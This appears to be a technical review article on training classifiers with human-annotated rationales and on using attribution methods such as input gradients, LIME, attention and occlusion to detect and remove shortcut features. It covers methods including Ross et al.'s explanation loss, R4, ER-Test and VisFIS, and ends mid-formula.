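# Training Models on Human Rationales, and Using Explanations to Find and Repair Shortcuts and Bias

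## Rationales, attributions and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, after training on examples that people have labelled. Ordinary training data contain only the labels, but people can also mark the words, pixels or measurements that justify them, and since 2007 researchers have trained classifiers on those marks. In related work, researchers compute an explanation of what a trained classifier relies on, look for anything it should not rely on, and repair the classifier. Both approaches address classifiers that give right answers for wrong reasons.

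The standard case is a large project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) But a simpler system in the same study, which produced readable rules, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would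 have put asthmatics in danger.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing and did not use them on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they worried that nobody could read the networks well enough to know what else needed fixing. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) retell the case in *Right for the Right Reasons*, with readmission instead of death as the outcome, and draw a distinction from it: a model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but right for the right reasons only if its rules also generalise and fit what experts know.

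### When a cue is a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, so location predicted the label as well as shape did, and the network learned to use location. The usual test could not reveal this, because developers make the test set by randomly splitting the same pool of data used for training, so the test pictures repeat the pattern. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ from the training data, for example because the shortcut no longer predicts the label. On pictures where location no longer predicted shape, the network did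 no better than guessing.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector for X-rays that did well on scans from some hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals.

What counts as a shortcut depends on what someone wants the model to do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates the features of an input that are relevant to the task from those that are not. Any correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label is spurious, however strong it is, and it becomes a problem when a model bases its decisions on it. If the task is to sort photographs into land birds and water birds, water in the background is a spurious feature, even though water birds do spend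 more time on water. If the task were to sort by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird's plumage spurious. The photographs and labels are identical in both tasks, so a person has to specify which one is meant, no matter how much of this data there is.

An out-of-distribution test would settle whether a model uses the wrong cue, but the right data can be hard to get. Testing the asthma rule would require data on asthmatics with pneumonia who received ordinary care, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to collect a cleaner dataset is usually unethical. This difficulty is the strongest practical reason to look at a model's evidence directly.

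### Four ways to compute an attribution

A rationale is the part of an input (words, pixels, features) that a person marks as justifying the label. An attribution gives each part of the input a score that estimates how much that part contributed to the model's output. A text of twenty words gets twenty scores, which can be compared with the human marks. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists the main families of methods, and four kinds matter most here.

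The input gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input value. If a tiny increase in one pixel would change the predicted probability a lot, that pixel has a large gradient. A word can't be increased slightly, so for text, researchers take the slope with respect to the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. Gradients take little computation, but they can mislead, because when the model is very sure of its answer, small changes hardly move the output and all the gradients may be close to zero.

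In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer rebuilds the representation of a word as a weighted average over the words of the text. Attention weights are the weights in that average. A classifier such as BERT predicts its label from one special position, so the last layer's attention weights at that position can serve as scores for the words. Using them requires no extra computation, but they describe only one layer, and the earlier layers have already mixed information from different words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, therefore call last-layer attention a local technique, in contrast to global ones that follow information through the whole model.

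Occlusion, the most direct method, deletes or masks one word, runs the model again, and scores the word by the drop in the predicted label's probability. It needs one extra run per word and handles repetition badly. If a review contains "great" twice, deleting either copy may change almost nothing, so both copies score low even though the model depends on the word.

Surrogate methods approximate the model near one input with something simple enough to read. The best known is LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro and Singh, 2016) introduced to explain any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by masking different parts of it, records the model's output on each copy, and fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the results. The parts with large coefficients are the explanation. Because the copies are a random sample, the explanation has sampling error,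 which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines. LIME is also too slow to explain a whole dataset again at every step of training.

These methods do not always agree. Ross and colleagues joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours so that either set predicted the label. Their network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test data, so the network was using them. Input gradients showed this, but LIME found only one important feature, a tumour measurement. Some disagreement is legitimate, though. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) shows that one prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of input features, and that two popular classes of methods target different ones.

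### Plausible and faithful explanations

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with human rationales or, more loosely, how convincing people find it. Faithfulness, which some papers call "fidelity", is how well the explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. An explanation can have either without the other.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, but relied on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". An explanation that highlights "Posting" is faithful but implausible. Highlighting "church" in the same post would be plausible but unfaithful for this classifier, which is worse for anyone looking for shortcuts because it hides the classifier's reliance on headers.

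Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because someone who knew what the model was doing would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness is not established by showing that people make better decisions with explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every explanation would be false.

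The usual substitute is to erase words and measure how the prediction changes. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full input, and r the words the explanation picks out. Comprehensiveness is p(x) − p(x without r), which should be large if the prediction depended on those words. Sufficiency is p(x) − p(r alone), which should be small if those words were enough for the prediction. Both measures have the same weakness as occlusion, because a text with words removed is unlike anything the model saw in training.

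### How people supply rationales

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations for language tasks and found that people, mostly crowd workers, wrote or marked more than 90% of them. Some datasets contain highlights, which are rationales in the sense above. Others contain free-text rationales, which are justifications written in sentences and can include facts missing from the input. Annotators may be told to mark the words that "support" the label or those "essential" to it, and the wording changes what they mark.

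e-SNLI has both kinds. It adds explanations to a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither (a neutral pair). Workers saw the pair with its label already attached. They first highlighted the essential words and then had to use them in a written explanation. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands. There were separate rules for each label: at least one highlighted word in the first sentence for an implication, at least one in each sentence for a contradiction, and highlights only in the second sentence for a neutral pair. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the written explanations by hand and put the error rate at 9.62% overall, but at 19.55% for implications, where workers often gave only part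 of the reason.

The rule for neutral pairs is a problem for training on the highlights. A pair is neutral because the first sentence does not determine whether the second is true, and no set of words in the second sentence can show that. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that only the written explanation, not the highlights, justifies the neutral label. The same is true of any label based on the absence of something, such as "no personal attack".

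HateXplain, by Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), is a set of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three workers also highlighted the words behind the label, on average about 5.5 of a post's 23 words. To turn these highlights into a training target, Mathew and colleagues wrote each worker's marks as a row of ones and zeros, averaged the rows, and rescaled the result so that it summed to one, as attention weights do. The researchers choose how sharp the rescaling is, so the target depends partly on them as well as on the workers. If a post of four words has the averages 0, 1, 0.67 and 0, a mild setting gives targets of 0.15, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.15, and a sharp one gives roughly 0.01, 0.83, 0.16 and 0.01. Normal posts have no highlights, so their target gives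 every word the same weight.

Training on these targets gave an early sign that explanations can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. In one of the recurrent networks that Mathew and colleagues tested, agreement between the attention weights and the human marks rose from 0.369 to 0.506 (token F1, where 1 is a perfect match). Of the two faithfulness measures, comprehensiveness barely changed (0.278 to 0.281) and sufficiency got slightly worse.

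The HateXplain labels are not very reliable. Agreement between workers was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a newer model disagreed with the HateXplain label, and judged 335 to be problematic, possibly because of labelling faults. They reviewed only disagreements, so this is not an error rate for the whole dataset, but it does mean that some of the dataset's rationales justify a label that an expert would reject.

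### The first method

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) started this line of work. Its aim was to get more out of each label, because labels were expensive, rather than to find shortcuts. An annotator who reads a film review closely enough to label it has already found the reasons for the label, so marking them should take little extra time. One of the three researchers marked 1,800 reviews, highlighting about eight or nine phrases per review that indicated whether to see the film or avoid it.

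Their classifier was a linear support vector machine. It learns a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and reads the label from the sign of the total. Write x for the review, w for the weights and y for the label, which is +1 or −1. Training looks for small weights such that y(w·x) ≥ 1 for each review, and charges a penalty for exceptions. For each highlighted phrase, Zaidan and colleagues made a contrast document v, the same review with that phrase deleted, and added a further requirement:

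y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ

The classifier's confidence in the right label must fall by at least μ when the phrase is removed. Exceptions again carry a penalty. Dividing by μ turns the requirement into an ordinary training example with the input (x − v)/μ, so standard software could train the classifier. The quantity w·x − w·v is also the phrase's occlusion score, so the method was, in effect, training a model to make its attributions agree with human marks, years before anyone described it that way.

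With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking rationales in only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. A classifier trained on the rationales alone did worse than one trained on the reviews with the rationales removed, so they could not replace the surrounding text.

Marking rationales as well as labels took three of the four timed annotators very roughly twice as long as labelling alone, and took the fourth more than four times as long. If rationales double the time, the fair comparison is between 800 reviews with rationales and 1,600 without, which gave accuracies of 89.3% and 88.5%. That is a difference of less than two reviews on a test set of 200. The better argument for rationales is that they still helped when extra labels were adding little. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the experiment doesn't show whether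 rationales help when the data change.

Later researchers have taken the idea in three directions. Some penalise wrong explanations by adding an explanation loss to the training objective. This term grows when a chosen attribution (the guided attribution) disagrees with the rationale, and Ross and colleagues apply it to input gradients. Others change the training inputs but not the objective, using rationale-based data augmentation, for example by adding copies of each text with everything outside the rationale removed. Still others train as usual and use explanations only afterwards, to find the shortcut and remove it, much as Caruana and colleagues propose to delete the asthma term from their model.

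## The case for penalising explanations that people reject

When two cues predict the label equally well in training, the labels alone give no reason to prefer either. A person who knows which cue is wrong can supply that knowledge, and an explanation loss incorporates it into training. Ross and colleagues argue that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behaviour, making the explanation match what experts know should make the behaviour match it too.

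This argument can be made exact for input gradients. The gradient is the slope of the model's own output, whereas LIME fits an approximation to the model afterwards. If the slope with respect to a feature is zero at every possible input, changing that feature never changes the output, so the model does not use it. The method's main weakness is that training can check the slope only at the training examples, so the model may still use the feature on other inputs.

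### The loss, term by term

For one training example, the loss of Ross and colleagues is

L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂(Σₖ log pₖ)/∂xⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The full version adds up the first two terms over all the examples.

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. pₖ is the model's predicted probability for class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the term shrinks as the correct class becomes more probable. The second term is the explanation loss. Aⱼ is 1 if a person has marked feature j as irrelevant to this example and 0 otherwise, so A is the opposite of a rationale. The derivative is the input gradient for feature j, so the loss increases when a feature marked irrelevant has a steep slope. The last term is weight decay, a standard way to keep the network's weights θᵢ small.

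The logarithm in the second term worked best in practice, and the two-class case suggests why. Let z be the raw score that the network converts into a probability p. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so without the logarithm the penalty for using a shortcut would be tiny when the model is confident. The slope of log p + log(1 − p) is 1 − 2p, or −0.98 at the same point.

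Ross and colleagues decided against training the model to have large gradients on the relevant features, because a good model may have small gradients there too when an input is far from its decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also penalised gradients on the marked features rather than deleting those features, because people's marks may be imprecise. Examples without marks have A = 0 throughout and contribute only to the ordinary loss, so annotators don't need to mark the whole dataset.

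### A two-feature example

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the input has two features, x1 and x2, both equal to y in every training example. The first feature is real evidence and the second is a shortcut. The model is f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and its squared error on any training example is (y − w1·y − w2·y)², which equals (1 − w1 − w2)² because y² = 1.

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2). Gradient descent from zero updates both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5). This solution also has the smallest norm, so slight weight decay favours it. If the shortcut reverses in the test data, so that x1 = y but x2 = −y, the output becomes (w1 − w2)·y. This is zero for (0.5, 0.5), so the model cannot classify anything.

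The slope of f with respect to x2 is w2, so penalising the gradient of the shortcut gives a total loss of

(1 − w1 − w2)² + λw2²

Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only at (1, 0), so this is the only optimum for any positive λ. At this optimum, the model gets every example right on the reversed data.

The model can avoid the penalty here without raising the fitting loss, because x1 predicts the label as well as x2 does. If x1 were noisier, giving up x2 would raise the fitting loss, and λ would have to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the increase.

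### Removing planted shortcuts

Ross and colleagues tested their loss on shortcuts they had planted. Decoy MNIST starts from a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which their small network had a test accuracy of 96%. They added a 4×4 grey square to a random corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network's accuracy was now 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test. When they set A to 1 on the squares, test accuracy returned to its level on the original digits.

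They repeated this with the joined iris and tumour data, where the ordinary network depended on the iris measurements. When trained with a penalty on those four measurements, the network did almost equally well with and without them, on average over 350 random splits.

In both of these tests, the marks covered the shortcut exactly in every training example. A toy task gives some idea of how many marks the method needs. The inputs are images of 5×5 pixels in four possible colours. In one class, the four corner pixels all match and the three pixels in the top middle all differ. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule would give perfect accuracy, but the network learned the corner rule every time under ordinary training. Penalising its use of the corners made it switch to the top-middle rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset. Only 50 were needed when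 every training batch included annotated examples. The network used a mixture of the two rules across a wide range of settings, so a penalty that is too weak can leave a network still partly relying on a shortcut.

Marks can also reduce the amount of training data needed. With a penalty on every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 for ordinary training. A penalty on the corners had the opposite effect when data were scarce. This may be because the remaining rule is harder to learn, since three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

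### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Developers usually choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back from training. This fails when the validation set contains the same shortcut. In the two-feature example, validation data with x1 = x2 = y give zero error for both (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), so they provide no reason to prefer λ = 100 to λ = 0. On Decoy MNIST, validation would probably even favour the model with no penalty, because the grey square is an easier cue than the shape of the digit.

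Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. In their experiment, accuracy on clean test data peaked in the same region, and a tenfold error in λ₁ made little difference. If λ₁ is far too large, the classification loss becomes negligible and the model predicts no better than chance. The rule is sensible, but checking it on a new problem requires some out-of-distribution data, and the penalty is most useful when such data are hard to get.

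### Searching for other models without annotations

Ross and colleagues propose a procedure called find-another-explanation for cases where nobody knows which features to mark. They train a model normally and compute its input gradients on the training data. In each example, they mark every feature whose gradient is at least a set fraction (often 0.67) of the largest one, and use these marks as A. They then train a second model to avoid the marked features. They train a third to avoid the features marked for either of the first two, and continue until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then reviews the models and picks the one with the best reasons.

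On the toy images, the first model used the corners, the second used the top-middle pixels, and the third had nothing left to use and did no better than guessing. On the iris and tumour data, later models had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy because they used the iris measurements less. On Decoy MNIST, the second model matched the accuracy on clean digits, but the last one had started using the grey squares again in some cases. On the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high while test accuracy was unstable.

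The procedure doesn't require anyone to mark examples, but it still requires judgement. It penalises whatever the previous model used, including good evidence, so the new model is better only if the previous one was using a shortcut.

### Where the gradient is flat

Suppose a model's output is tanh(10·x2), where x2 is a shortcut that is always +1 or −1 in the data. The output is then almost exactly equal to x2, so it depends entirely on the shortcut. But the curve is nearly flat at both points, with a slope of about 0.00000008. Even with λ₁ = 1,000, which Ross and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the penalty on the squared slope is less than a hundred-billionth. The curve is steep only around x2 = 0, where there are no training examples. Taking the logarithm of the final probability does not help, because the flat part is inside the network.

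The penalty can even push training towards this outcome. For tanh(a·x2), the slope at x2 = 1 is 0.42 when a = 1, 0.14 when a = 2 and 0.03 when a = 3. A model that already uses the shortcut can therefore reduce its penalty by increasing a. Weight decay works against this, since a larger a requires larger weights.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) varies the irrelevant features within a certain range and penalises any resulting change in the model's output, instead of penalising the slope. On two real-world datasets, most of the paper's methods raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples by 3–10% over penalties on attributions, and combining the two kinds of penalty worked better than either alone.

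Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, return to the gradient but penalise it throughout a region around each training example. They call the method R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". Write m for the marks on irrelevant features and ξ for a shift of size less than ε. The loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over ξ of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where ℓ is the ordinary loss and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, so that only the marked features move and only their gradients count. The maximum picks out the steepest place that such a shift can reach.

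This gives a guarantee that the original penalty lacks. If the slope is at most δ everywhere in the region, moving the marked features by a distance of ε changes the output by at most δε, by the mean value theorem. (Ghitu and colleagues state a looser bound, δε(1 + ε/2). Their proof assumes that a limit on slope also limits curvature, which isn't true in general, but the simpler bound doesn't need that assumption.) In the tanh example, the output changes by 2 over a distance of 2, so the slope must be at least 1 somewhere in between.

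R4 finds that place only if the region is wide enough. Starting from x2 = 1, a shift of 0.5 reaches a slope of only 0.002, but a shift of 0.9 reaches a slope of 4.2. Ghitu and colleagues intend ε to be moderate or large, which is reasonable because the shifts affect only features that should not matter.

Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so they offer three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random shifts and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for a bad shift step by step, as researchers do to construct adversarial examples. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 passes a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network, forwards and then backwards, to get a bound that the gradient cannot exceed. This takes at most about four times as much computation as an ordinary pass, but the limits are always too wide.

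The published formulas for these approximations measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the original input, whereas the main loss above uses the gradient's size. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so penalising movement alone would do nothing about a linear shortcut. Implementations should therefore penalise the size.

The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the predefined group of test examples where the model does worst. The fourth column shows results from combining the output penalty of the 2023 work with the gradient penalty.

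| Dataset | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Output and gradient penalties | Rand-R4 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Decoy DERM (skin images, planted patch) | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Decoy IMDB (film reviews, planted word) | 0.1% | 64.7% | not tested | 74.0% | 83.0% | not tested |
| ISIC (skin cancer, real patches) | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
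| Plant (leaves, real backgrounds) | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The film reviews are the most extreme case. Ghitu and colleagues put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then inserted one of the two at random in each test review. A BERT classifier trained on labels alone misclassified almost every review in its worst group. Every version of R4 beat the plain gradient penalty on all five datasets, but none was best on all five, and some results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points for Rand-R4 on the plant images.

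They also adapted a pretrained image network to photographs in which people had identified the spurious regions. Adv-R4 raised a score for relative sensitivity to the relevant regions from 48.5 to 68.5 and kept accuracy at 99.1%, the same as ordinary training. The plain gradient penalty raised the score to only 51.6 and lowered accuracy to 95.5%.

A gradient penalty failed in a different way on the skin cancer data. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which ordinary networks use as a cue. The plain penalty improved accuracy on the worst group, but average accuracy across the groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the gradients had become almost completely insensitive to changes in the image, on both the lesion and the patch, and concluded that the network had learned poorly from both.

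Their most awkward finding for the older methods came from varying the share of annotated images and the amount of weight decay separately on Decoy MNIST. Changing the weight decay had a large effect on the gradient penalty's accuracy, while changing the share of annotated images had none. Adv-R4 behaved similarly. They suggest that weight decay may have produced much of the improvement reported in earlier studies. It can't explain all of it, since Ross and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without their penalty and still saw the jump from 55%. But a fair test of any explanation loss has to tune weight decay for the comparison model too. Cert-R4 needed no weight decay on this dataset and lost its advantage only when no images were annotated.

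Errors in the marks did more harm than gaps. Marks that were too large did the most harm, because they suppressed real evidence along with the shortcut. Marks in slightly the wrong place also hurt, while marks that were too small had little effect. R4 could work with marks on only 20% of the training examples.

Two limitations remain. Cert-R4 is sensitive to network size, and its accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers. Also, if the data contain several shortcuts and people mark only some of them, the model may rely more on the others.

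### The general form and an objection to it

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, write the whole family of methods in one line:

L = L_task + λ · Φ(r̂, r)

L_task is the ordinary loss, r is the human rationale, r̂ is the guided attribution, and Φ measures how much the two disagree. Ross and colleagues use input gradients for r̂ and a sum of squares over the irrelevant features for Φ. Other choices of r̂ include attention weights, the gradient multiplied by the input, and scores from a second model that learns to produce explanations. The rationale can also be a list of words that should matter, or of words that should not, such as the names of social groups, rather than marks on each example.

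Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, raise two objections to this form. First, many attribution methods do not reliably show what a model uses, so Φ may be correcting the wrong thing. Second, the two parts of the loss can pull the weights in opposite directions, so that the updates cancel out and training stalls.

Their alternative uses the rationales without attributions. They split an image network into a feature extractor and a classifier, with an extra linear layer between them. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, they update the whole network from the labels as usual. In the second, they black out everything outside the rationale, run the feature extractor on what remains, and adjust only the extra layer so that the features of the full image look more like those of the blacked-out one.

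Tao and Shokri tested this on very small training sets of triangles that point up or down, cartoon foxes and cats with differently shaped heads, and photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. With 60 bird photographs, training on labels alone gave 68.4% accuracy, the gradient penalty 74.9%, and the two-step method 86.0%. With 100 triangles the figures were 68.7%, 64.3% and 87.4%, in the same order, so the gradient penalty did worse than labels alone. When they added coloured squares to the bird photographs as a shortcut for the methods to remove, the gradient penalty reached only 73.3%, against 69.8% for labels alone and 87.8% for the two-step method.

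These results are hard to reconcile with the recovery on Decoy MNIST. One difference is scale. A few dozen images may be too few for a network to learn the right evidence, even when a penalty rules out the wrong evidence. Another difference is that the marks in these tasks show a small relevant region, such as a beak, instead of outlining the shortcut.

The evidence for cancelled updates is mixed. Tao and Shokri also trained their feature comparison and the labels together in a single step. On 60 bird photographs, this lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 77.2%, as their theory predicts. On 100 triangles it made no real difference (87.1% against 87.4%), and on 50 triangles joint training did slightly better. So for the triangles, their method's advantage over the gradient penalty must come mostly from comparing features instead of gradients.

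They also argue that rationales are worth the money. At the prices they quote, a label costs 1.2 cents and a box around part of an image costs 3.6 cents, so getting both costs four times as much as a label alone. On the fox and cat images, 50 images with both ($2.40) did as well as 500 with only labels ($6.00). But 500 images with both ($24) did slightly worse than 1,500 with only labels ($18). On this task, rationales were the better purchase only when the dataset was very small, unless the images themselves were expensive to collect.

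### Matching attention to highlighted words

With text, people usually mark the words that matter, so the loss pulls the model's scores towards those words instead of pushing them away from a known shortcut. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) did this with BERT and the e-SNLI sentence pairs in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. Models trained on such pairs often guess the label from the second sentence alone, and the researchers hoped human rationales would direct the models to both sentences.

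The target gives equal weight to each marked word and none to the others. If a worker marked five words, each has a target of 0.2. BERT's last layer computes several separate sets of attention weights, called heads, and the loss compares the supervised heads with the target:

L = L_task + (λ/H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

Here aₕᵢ is the attention that head h gives to word i, dᵢ is the target for that word, and H is the number of supervised heads. Supervising the best three heads worked better than supervising all twelve, probably because different heads have different functions.

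Stacey and colleagues also worked around the problem with neutral pairs, for which workers had to highlight words in the second sentence only. They made a second target from the written explanations by marking every word of the pair that also appeared in the explanation, apart from very common words. They normally averaged this target with the one from the highlights, but where the highlights covered only the second sentence, they used the target from the written explanation alone.

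Averaged over 25 training runs, accuracy on the ordinary test set rose from 89.77% to 90.17%. On the test pairs that a model could not solve from the second sentence alone, it rose from 79.36% to 80.15%. Accuracy also rose by 0.84 and 0.91 points on the two test sets of MNLI, a separate collection of sentence pairs. It rose by 1.59 points on HANS, which contains pairs designed to defeat simple rules about word order and overlap, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy did not improve on ANLI, a deliberately difficult collection.

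The gains are small but appear to be real. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the targets within each sentence, accuracy on the ordinary test set fell to 89.50%, below that of a model with no attention loss. A stronger model, DeBERTa, gained less, improving from 92.59% to 92.69%. The attention weights changed far more than the accuracy did. With all twelve heads supervised, the share of attention on the first sentence and the marker after it rose from 23% to 51%, and the share on punctuation fell from 14% to 1%. This change alone does not prove that the model's answers depend on different words.

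ER-Test reported larger effects. Joshi and colleagues combined three kinds of attribution with six measures of disagreement between attribution and rationale, and tested each combination on the same kind of data it was trained on and on data from elsewhere. For sentiment, they trained on short film reviews. On other short reviews, where ordinary training already reached 94.2% accuracy, no combination did significantly better. On long film reviews, using attention weights as the attribution and a loss based on its absolute difference from the rationale raised accuracy from 89.8% to 96.2%. For sentence pairs, they trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, where the best combination raised macro F1 (the average across classes of a score combining precision and recall) from 46.2 to 55.3.

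Joshi and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and the results for ordinary training on the long reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, about as large as the gain. Their model for sentence pairs also started low. For comparison, BERT reached about 72% accuracy on MNLI without any rationales in Stacey and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy and macro F1 are different measures, but a nine-point gain is easier from a low starting point. The choice of attribution method mattered too. Some combinations that used a learned explainer did much worse than ordinary training, with accuracy on the long reviews as low as 74.7%.

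Rationales that took less work to produce did surprisingly well. Joshi and colleagues replaced the individual marks with general lists of emotional words, and the results on unfamiliar reviews were about as good. They also tried marking only 5% of the training examples, choosing those where the ordinary model's highest attribution scores were lowest. This gave 96.5% on the long reviews, slightly more than the 95.5% from marking everything. But marking 15% or 50% often gave worse results than marking 5%, which is hard to explain except as noise or a flaw in how they chose the examples. On artificial tests of specific skills, such as handling negation or typing errors, only the fully marked training set beat ordinary training.

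They then timed crowd workers. Labelling a review took 141 seconds, adding a rationale to an already labelled review took 110 seconds, and doing both together took 263 seconds. On the unfamiliar datasets, 30 minutes spent on rationales worked about as well as 24 hours spent on new labels. But 30 minutes is only enough for 16 rationales, and the new labels came from different people than the original ones. Small batches of new labels made the model slightly worse at first, so the comparison overstates the advantage of rationales. With 48 hours to spend, new labels did better than rationales alone.

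Researchers still use the idea with larger models. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, describe CHARM, a system that detects moral themes such as care, fairness and loyalty in online posts. It uses LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model with eight billion parameters. One component, the rationale selector, learns from human-marked spans to predict whether each word belongs to a rationale. CHARM then combines the selector's scores with the model's own attention:

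a = (1 − α)·a_base + α·a_rat

The system learns α during training and uses the weights a to average the word representations into a single summary of the post. The rationales therefore affect the calculation directly, instead of only adding a penalty during training.

Fu and Rizoiu retrained the system without rationales to measure their effect. F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.65 on Reddit comments and from 0.67 to 0.60 on a set of short moral scenarios, which has only 132 items. F1 did not change on news articles or on a collection of everyday social rules. Removing another component, which scores each post for kinds of cooperation, lowered F1 on the moral scenarios more, to 0.50.

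The rationales had a much larger effect on the explanations. The overlap between the selected words and the human marks rose from 0.14 to 0.62. Comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction when the selected words are removed, rose from 0.04 to 0.25. Some of the increase in comprehensiveness follows from the design, because the selector's scores help determine which words enter the summary.

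## The case for using rationales to change the training inputs

A model can reduce an explanation loss by changing only its attributions while still using the shortcut, as the flat gradients of tanh(10·x2) showed. Changing the training inputs is meant to prevent this. If the shortcut is missing from an input, the model has to predict the label from what is left, whatever its attributions look like.

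Suppose a training example has x1 = x2 = 1 and label 1. If we replace the shortcut x2 with 0, the label is still 1, but the model now outputs tanh(0) = 0, so its squared error on this copy is 1. If we instead keep x2 and replace the real evidence x1 with 0, the model still outputs almost exactly 1, although the input contains no legitimate evidence for either label. Both copies expose the shortcut, however flat the gradients are.

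A flexible network could still follow x2 when both features are present, follow x1 when x2 is missing, and output 0 when x1 is missing. It would fit all the altered copies but fail when the shortcut reversed. The method relies on such a rule being harder to learn than using x1 alone.

### The four VisFIS objectives

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines two objectives that alter the inputs with two that constrain attributions. The task is visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image by choosing from a fixed list. An object detector first divides the image into boxes and describes each box with a list of numbers. The rationale e marks the boxes that matter for the question. To hide a box, VisFIS replaces its numbers with −1.

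The sufficiency objective keeps the boxes in the rationale, hides the others and asks for the same answer as before:

L_suff = cross-entropy(f(x_e), y)

Here x_e is the image with only the rationale visible. Cross-entropy is the ordinary classification loss, the negative log of the probability the model gives the right answer. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on the full image but 0.2 on the rationale alone has losses of 0.11 and 1.61, so training pushes it to predict the right answer from the rationale.

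The uncertainty objective hides the rationale and keeps everything else, which gives the input x_u. The model should then have no idea of the answer:

L_unc = KL(uniform, f(x_u))

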